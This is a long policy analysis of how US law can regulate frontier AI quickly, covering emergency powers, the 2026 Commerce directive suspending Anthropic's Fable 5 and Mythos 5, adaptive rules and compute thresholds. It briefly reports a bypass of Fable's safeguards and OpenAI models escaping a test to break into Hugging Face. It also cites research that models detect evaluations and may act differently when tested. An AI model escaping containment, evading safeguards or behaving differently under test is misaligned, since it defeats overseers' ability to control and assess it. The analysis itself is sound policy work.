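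Comments also help a rule survive in court, provided the agency answers them. In June 2024 the Supreme Court paused an EPA plan to reduce air pollution that drifts between states. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and five justices thought the EPA had probably not given an adequate answer. Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, found that agencies finish economically significant rules sooner when more types of staff work closely on them, but the faster rules appeared more likely to lose in court.

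The same procedure makes a finished rule harder to remove. Trump could cancel Biden's AI order with a signature, but repealing a final reporting rule would have required the Commerce Department to publish a new proposal, take comments and give reasons a judge would accept. In 1983 the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because officials had not adequately explained their decision. Pierce counts that ruling among the main causes of ossification.

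## What emergency powers exist, and what happened when one was used on an AI model?

When a federal agency cannot wait years to finish a rule, it has several lawful ways to act within weeks or even hours. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them, a letter to Anthropic, and that evening the company switched off its two most capable AI models for every customer worldwide.

The table lists the main emergency powers. The last two come from aviation and workplace safety, where agencies have used them for decades.

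| Tool | Who may use it | What they must find | How long it lasts | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good cause exception | Any agency | Notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | As long as the rule does | Courts |
| Interim final rule | Any agency, usually through the good cause exception | The same | Until the agency changes it | Courts, and commenters afterwards |
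| Interim export control | Commerce Secretary | The technology is essential to national security | No end date | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | An unacceptable risk that the item will reach certain users, such as foreign military intelligence | No end date | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Defense Production Act reports | President, through a department | The government needs the information for national defence | While the order and the act remain in force | Courts |
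| Emergency economic powers | President | An unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | One year, renewable | Courts, and Congress subject to a veto |
| Emergency airworthiness directive | Federal Aviation Administration | An unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share | Until the agency replaces it | Courts |
| Emergency temporary standard | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | A grave danger to workers that makes the standard necessary | About six months | Courts |

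### Acting first and taking comments later

An agency that invokes the good cause exception publishes its rule with its reasons for not waiting. It often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments and may be revised afterwards. The "interim" label does not limit how long the rule can last. The regulation that Commerce cited against Anthropic in 2026 began as an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021).

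Courts read the exception narrowly, and an agency that created its own emergency by waiting usually loses. So if tests showed a year in advance that AI models were nearing a dangerous ability, an agency that did nothing until the last month would struggle to argue that it had no time for public comment.

On 5 November 2021, two agencies published emergency rules on COVID-19 vaccination. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required employers with at least 100 staff to have their workers vaccinated or tested weekly, which affected about 84 million people. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, required vaccination for staff at hospitals and other providers. An appeals court blocked OSHA's rule the next day, and another court revived it in December. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court stopped it by six votes to three and let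 the hospital rule go ahead by five votes to four.

The two agencies had acted equally fast against the same virus, but under different statutes. The majority held that OSHA's law covers the dangers of work, while people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. Hospitals had long been required to meet health and safety conditions to receive Medicare money, and the Court accepted the approaching winter as sufficient reason to skip public comment. OSHA had issued nine emergency standards before, and of the six challenged in court, only one survived in full. An agency that stretched a general statute to cover a new AI risk would be in much the same position as OSHA.

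Aviation regulators have an easier time. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share, it can send an emergency airworthiness directive straight to the known owners and operators, who must comply as soon as they receive it. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 of the aircraft until their operators had inspected them, and on 24 January it approved an inspection method that let them fly again.

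Such a directive specifies the aircraft, the fault and the repair that ends the restriction. The FAA can be this specific because it certified the design and manufacturers must report defects to it, whereas no federal agency certifies frontier models.

A fast directive can still be wrong. In November 2018, nine days after a 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia, the FAA sent operators an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to a faulty sensor, but let the aircraft keep flying. A second MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia four months later, killing 157 people.

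### The 2023 reporting duty and the 2025 diffusion rule

President Biden had already used the Defense Production Act, the basis for Commerce's unfinished reporting rule, to impose the same reporting duty. His executive order of October 2023 gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports, well before it proposed the rule. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. In late January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel developers to report, including on their safety tests.

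The government imposed a reporting duty for frontier AI within about three months of President Biden's order, without a comment period. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden issued it, which removed the duty's legal basis. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

A week before Trump's inauguration, Commerce had also issued the AI diffusion rule, an interim final rule that limited how many advanced chips companies could export to most countries. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, the first export control on model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described a policy of not enforcing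 the rule, which suggests that it had still not been formally rescinded more than a year after the announcement.

Both measures took effect quickly and lapsed quickly. A published rule is harder to remove than an executive order, but an administration can decline to enforce a rule it has not yet repealed, as happened with the diffusion rule.

### Powers over exports and foreign dealings

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. According to the U.S. Code, identification must involve several agencies and include a notice and comment period. The Commerce Secretary may then impose interim controls on those technologies, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". The statute sets no end date for interim controls.

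Commerce was slow to use the ordinary route. It asked for comments in 2019 and 2020 on which technologies to cover, and a congressional advisory commission later criticised its delay in taking further action, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported.

An is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, is much quicker. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about sales to certain customers in China. It does not publish them, and they often come before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

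Commerce can send one kind of letter only if it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries. Officials then review licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*.

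The president also has emergency economic powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents can renew an emergency every year, and have kept the one over Iran in effect since 1979. The Treasury has used the law to bar some cloud services to Russia, so it may come closer than export law to covering remote use of an AI model. But the law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judges it an even weaker basis than export law for restricting a model.

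### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. A week earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to new models before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

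Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

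Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Bloomberg, in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that Lutnick had given no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be accurate if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

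*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a fuller public account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw Fable. By his account, the letter was a last resort. According to another report, based on a single source, officials worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this concern with it.

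Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no developer could release a new one. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones could find the same flaws. This evidence comes from the company itself, though officials published nothing to rebut it.

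The company wanted Congress to let officials block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar in an essay days before the letter, including outside assessment of the models and protection against political favouritism.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had lost access in the middle of its evaluation. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether it had followed the notice process,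 and what would persuade it to lift the order.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

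Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The letter did not cover Fable, the version the public used. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, at first only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

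A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse.

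Legion dropped its suit once access returned. Its lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said an agency had shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

Commerce controls "technology", which its regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights fit this definition best, because anyone who copies them can run the model. But Anthropic's weights never left its servers, and the letter controlled the models themselves. Mayer Brown considered this a first and noted that the letter did not identify the item for which the models were supposedly required. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might count as technology, for instance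 if they helped someone build cyberattack tools. That theory would more easily justify controlling dangerous answers than controlling all use by foreigners.

It is also doubtful that using a model remotely is an export. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

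The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned of this technique, called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing it to sharing compiled software. Export regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

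Commerce had imposed a licence requirement on most of the world before. In January 2020 it published an interim final rule, with a technical definition, that required licences for software that uses AI to analyse satellite images, for every country except Canada. In 2026, for the first time, it based a worldwide requirement on the military-intelligence regulation, which concerns a short list of countries. That regulation also covers the listed services' agents outside their own countries, and a spy can easily open an account from somewhere else. But to extend the requirement to a British government laboratory or a Canadian programmer, Commerce had to treat every foreign user as a possible front for those services.

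The other legal basis, the interim control, applies only to technologies that the government has identified through the notice-and-comment process. The four House members asked on what basis Commerce could bypass that process. The same section forbids controls on the informational materials that the emergency economic powers law exempts, so Legion could use that argument against the export directive too.

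Legion would still have had a hard case. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that they had exceeded their powers, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) noted. After *Loper Bright*, a judge who reached that argument would have decided independently what "export" means. But judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, and Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

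### What the directive achieved and what it cost

Commerce issued the directive three days after the models' release, and Anthropic complied within hours. The department had taken ten months to draft its 2024 reporting rule. The directive took effect this quickly largely because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and chose to obey before arguing. Commerce could not have recalled a model whose weights were already on thousands of computers abroad, and a company that refused might have kept its model running while the government went to court.

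There is a reasonable case for acting before the facts are settled. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless (2026) describes this approach as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. If officials act and are wrong, customers lose some weeks of service, but if they wait and the danger is real, a foreign intelligence service may already have what it wanted. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by about 12% in 18 days, so a short pause does little to reduce a developer's technical lead, though it can do a good deal more harm to a small customer such as Legion.

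The letter was much less precise than an airworthiness directive. Lutnick restricted only foreigners' access, but Americans lost access too. His order applied only to Anthropic, although the company's tests suggested that its competitors' models could do the same things. The choice of company raised suspicion because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one developer, but OpenAI received no order.

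A control's precision depends partly on what triggers it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability, whether or not adversaries already have that ability. Anthropic's defence assumes the first test. The second is easier to apply and could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer thinks the second test has more merit than its critics admit, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. Lutnick never announced which test he was using, so other developers could not tell whether their models might be restricted too.

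Commerce also kept its reasons private. The public learned the terms of the first letter because journalists obtained copies. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That statement gave other companies no standard to meet. The government could have published the legal basis and the conditions for lifting the order while withholding any details of a bypass that could help attackers.

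The lack of a ruling on Legion's suit points to a general weakness in reviewing short emergency orders, which can hurt a company and end before a judge considers them. The Pentagon's blacklisting lasted longer, and courts did examine it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's record "slim" and, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. That ruling took about six months to arrive. In another suit, a divided appeals court panel in Washington ruled the other way, accepting the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

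It is unknown whether the June directive prevented any harm, because the government never published its evidence and nobody can know what foreign intelligence services would have done with another 18 days of access. One case with a cooperative company is also not enough to show how often officials would use the power or whether they would use it fairly.

Congress could remove some of these faults while keeping most of the speed of emergency powers. The workplace safety law already requires OSHA to replace an emergency standard with a permanent one within six months, and an airworthiness directive specifies what an airline must do to get its aircraft flying again. A statute on unsafe AI models could require each emergency order to carry an expiry date and state what the developer must fix. It could also give the developer a hearing within days, while still letting officials send the first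 letter immediately.

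## Can rules be written so that they change as AI changes?

An expiry date forces officials to reconsider an emergency order, and lawmakers can build a similar review into ordinary rules. Adaptive regulation means rules designed to be reviewed and changed as evidence arrives. If it works, an agency spends years on a full rulemaking only once and makes later changes faster. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy that resembles Collingridge's: acting early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. One way to act before the evidence exists is to adopt a rule that includes a process for gathering evidence and revising the rule.

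### How often planned reviews happen

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had done this. A programme qualified if the agency had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch and someone had made a systematic effort to collect new evidence for the review.

They found 32 candidates, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, and only five qualified. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Other agencies gathered evidence but did not act on it. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no study that had led to a change. The search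 was informal, so it may have missed some reviews.

Air pollution is the best example among the five. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research, an outside committee checks the summary, and officials decide whether to change the limit. The EPA missed the five-year schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it did review all six limits, tightening some and relaxing others.

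The reviews also changed what the EPA measured. Its early limits on airborne particles covered dust and soot of every size. As research showed that smaller particles did more harm, the agency switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres in diameter, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress funded a ten-year research programme to provide evidence for upcoming reviews.

Reviews of nutrition guidelines fared worse. An expert board used to update the guidelines about every five years, but it lost its core federal funding in 1995 and has since had to find sponsors for each review. McCray and colleagues noticed that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed the adaptive features on the agencies. Officials told them that new rules stretched their budgets and left no money to review existing ones.

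### Ways to build change into a rule

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a decision, but a gridlocked Congress may let a law expire without meaning to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, had wide support in industry and in both parties. It still expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress could not agree on an extension, and the lapse lasted six weeks. A review clause instead keeps the law in force while someone reports on whether to change it. When a review clause fails, it is usually because nobody writes the report or nobody acts on it.

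Congress can also let an agency change a threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering a version with slower connections, which fell outside the rule. Commerce closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed limit and adding a measure of computing power per unit of chip area. It could do this in a year because export rules are exempt from notice and comment. But Nvidia sold the modified chips legally for most of that year.

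Some legal thresholds are updated by formula, without a new decision each time. US companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain size, and the FTC adjusts that size every year in line with national output. The threshold has risen from the $50 million Congress set in 2000 to $126.4 million in 2025. This works because the measure of national output is widely accepted. AI rules have no equivalent index because, as Lewis argues, AI capability has no proper scale.

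A rule can also refer to a technical standard that engineers keep up to date. But a federal rule can incorporate only a specific edition of a standard, and a new edition has no legal force until the agency amends the rule. The workplace safety agency's rule on flammable liquids is still based on a fire-protection code from 1969. Texas avoided this problem in its AI law, in force since January 2026. Under that law, a company that finds its own violation has a defence if it substantially follows the "most recent version" of a federal framework for generative AI. But this means Texas legislators have accepted future versions of the framework without knowing what they will contain.

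Outcome-based duties need the least updating, because they specify a result and leave the method to the company. The 1970 workplace safety law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. When a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, no regulation mentioned killer whales, but the government could still penalise the company under this law. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2014. However, the penalty came after the death and was $7,000. The Senate's proposed duty of care for AI developers would have the same weakness if officials could enforce it only after a disaster.

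A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules. Utah has one for AI, and in January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew common prescriptions, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The state learns how often the AI is wrong before it decides whether to change its medical rules.

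The evidence on sandboxes comes mostly from finance. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli et al., 2024) studied the sandbox that the UK's financial regulator opened in 2016. Companies that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by half. This shows that sandboxes help companies raise money, but investment is a poor measure of whether the regulator learned anything or customers were better protected. Sandboxes also suit narrow products better than frontier models. Utah can stop a prescription trial, but a trial of a model that might help someone build a weapon could do irreversible harm.

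The FDA's "predetermined change control plan" is the closest thing to a rule that changes along with the AI. A maker of medical software normally needs new clearance for any significant change, which is awkward for software that improves by retraining. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a change control plan together with the product. The plan lists the changes the maker intends, the data and tests it will use to check each one, the results that would count as passing, and the risks. The maker can then make those changes without new clearance. An early version of such a plan covered Caption Health's software for guiding heart ultrasound scans, which the FDA authorised in 2020.

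The FDA can approve a plan for changes to a device because the device has one intended use, and a change that goes beyond that use needs a new application. Developers of general-purpose models can't list the abilities that the next round of training will produce. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a more flexible model from drug regulation called adaptive licensing. Regulators approve a drug earlier for a limited group of patients, track everyone who takes it, and widen or narrow the licence as results come in. Anthropic's release of Mythos to a small group of partners was similar, but no licence depended on the results.

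### Why 10^26?

A carefully chosen compute threshold can quickly become unsuitable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could define better conditions, and told the department to update them regularly. The department's 2024 proposal kept the number, and the order was revoked before anyone revised it. California and others then copied the same number.

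The order did not explain the figure, but a compute threshold has clear advantages. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but can't test the model until it exists. Compute is expensive, so the rule does not affect universities and small firms. As of 2023, more compute had reliably produced more capable models. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A threshold five times higher would cover the next generation of models but none already on sale.

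On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, announced that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, some with far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out there that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

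California counts a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started training, a single model above the compute threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But duties that apply only to frontier models would not cover a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that relying on the threshold alone had kept the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had opposed the California law but afterwards asked the state to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

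### Which way should the threshold move?

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A rough calculation suggests that even 10^25 may be too high, if the purpose is to catch models as capable as those the 2023 order had in mind. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After t months, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need

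compute = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

After three years, or 4.5 halvings, the figure would be about 4 × 10^24. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers' range for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, which gives results from 7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25.

In 2025 many lawyers worried about the opposite problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that as computing got cheaper, more companies would cross 10^26 operations and the law would cover developers it was never meant for. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 45 and 148 models above that line by the end of 2028.

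Both worries are reasonable because they assume different purposes for the rule. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve, and it will eventually reach small companies. If the rule is meant only for companies at the frontier, the threshold has to rise as they spend more. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But it only works if officials know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret, and it would stop covering models with dangers that were new in 2023 once the leading companies moved on to much larger runs.

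California's statute calls for definitions that cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department can only advise the legislature, as a California Assembly committee analysis explains. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power. If the department recommends a threshold of 10^25 in January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold over those twelve months. The European Commission, by contrast,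 can change its threshold without a new act of parliament.

California's previous attempt, SB 1047, would have created a faster procedure by requiring a state agency to update the definition by regulation every year, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

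### What could replace the compute threshold

| Trigger | When officials can know it | How a dangerous model could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Better algorithms, or training on a stronger model's answers |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Tests that are too easy or too few |
| Developer's revenue or spending | At any time, from company accounts | A small developer builds it |
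| List kept by an agency | Once the agency has acted | Delay, lawsuits or political pressure |

A size trigger applies rules according to the size of the company, not the properties of its models. California's heavier duties, for example, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a trigger is easy to audit and hard to avoid by using a more efficient algorithm. However, AI spending grows so fast that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). A spending trigger of $500 million a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023, although it was already one of the leading developers. A size trigger also misses newcomers. The Chinese company DeepSeek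 reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, which competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

An agency could instead name the developers or models it wants to cover. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators do this for large financial companies other than banks. The council listed four. One, the insurer MetLife, sued and won in 2016, and by October 2018 the council had taken the other three off the list. Officials can update a list in response to anything they learn, including things no formula would capture, but they have to defend each entry separately against a company that can afford good lawyers.

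These triggers can also be combined. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should only be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and that other evidence should decide what the developer must do. Setting the threshold somewhat too low then matters less, because crossing it only triggers a set of tests, but a threshold that is too high still lets some models through unexamined.

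### If-then rules

An if-then rule gives a developer a duty when its model is measured to have a certain ability. For example, if a model can give a person with basic technical training real help towards making a biological weapon, its developer must secure the weights and block such requests before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company safety frameworks that already work in roughly this way, with the dangerous abilities specified in advance. Similar rules can govern the pace of development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone, as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model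 predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure does not capture what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as writing code.

Government could set the conditions too. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. Agencies would publish the levels within six months. California's November proposals would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and at release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

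An if-then rule doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, because it refers to what a model can do, but it depends on tests to detect that ability. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that completes a certain dangerous task at least one time in ten. A tester makes six attempts, as METR does with each task. A model exactly at the legal limit will fail all six 53% of the time (0.9^6), and the tester would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. When one attempt takes days and needs expert graders, 29 may take more time than the developer or the agency is willing to spend.

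More attempts do not help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. An AI model could do the same without anyone programming it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

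Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is also getting harder, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that this is true of measuring capabilities in general. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the safety level Anthropic assigned the model, but argued that the company's assessment process was breaking down and would not reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

One remedy is to decide in advance what happens when the tests are inconclusive. A law could require the safeguards unless the developer shows that the model lacks the ability. Developers would then have a reason to fund better tests, whereas under the opposite rule they benefit from weak ones. But the safeguards would also apply to harmless models that nobody can prove harmless, and those could become the majority as tests fall behind.

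### Objections and replies

Companies object that they can't plan around a rule that keeps changing. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would prefer a badly designed rule to a changing one, which may be why industry has never campaigned for regular reviews. The air pollution programme gives the objection some support. In February 2024 the EPA cut its yearly limit on fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9, and in November 2025, under a new president, it asked a court to throw out the new limit. The usual reply is that ordinary rules also change abruptly, as AI companies saw with the diffusion rule, and that a published timetable at least tells companies when to expect a change. This is convincing when a rule changes because of new evidence, but much less so when it changes because of an election.

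AI companies have reason to influence any body that can update the rules, and they have both the money and most of the technical knowledge. All five successful programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from the people who change the rule. Aviation shows why this separation matters. After cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners in 1974, critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the crash investigators' recommendations. Congress responded by making the investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board, independent of the Department of Transportation. By 2010 the board had made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities had carried out more than 80% of them.

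Separation protects the experts better from industry than from a president. In January 2025 the EPA dismissed every member of the committee that checks its air pollution science. Since *Slaughter*, a president can also remove the members of a safety board at will, so an AI body would need some other protection, such as a duty to publish its assessments before officials decide.

Congress may let an agency fill in a law's details only if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and a private body may advise the agency but not decide. The Supreme Court applied this test generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it voted six to three to uphold a telephone subsidy whose size the FCC sets with a private company's help. A statute that let an agency revise a compute threshold to cover models posing a defined catastrophic risk would probably pass. A statute that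 simply empowered an agency to regulate "advanced AI" would be more vulnerable to challenge. Even a lawful revision would normally need public notice and comment unless Congress said otherwise.

The best-supported objection is that the reviews won't happen. A right to sue helps, since lawsuits got several EPA reviews started, and so does money set aside for the research. In 1984, Congress used a stronger method to get the EPA to write treatment standards for hazardous waste. It set deadlines, and if the agency missed one, a ban on burying the untreated waste would take effect automatically. Companies that would normally have welcomed delay now needed the EPA to finish, and the agency largely kept to the schedule. A federal AI law could similarly lower the compute threshold to 10^25 on a fixed date unless the agency has completed a review and chosen another figure. The automatic figure might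 well be wrong, but the developers it would cover have the training data needed to choose a better one.

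## Do governments with fewer obstacles keep pace?

An automatic deadline puts pressure on officials only if lawmakers don't postpone it. The European Union's AI Act set fixed dates for its main duties. In July 2026, six days before the largest group was due to apply, an amending law postponed most of that group by 16 months. The EU has no filibuster and no president who could have vetoed the original schedule.

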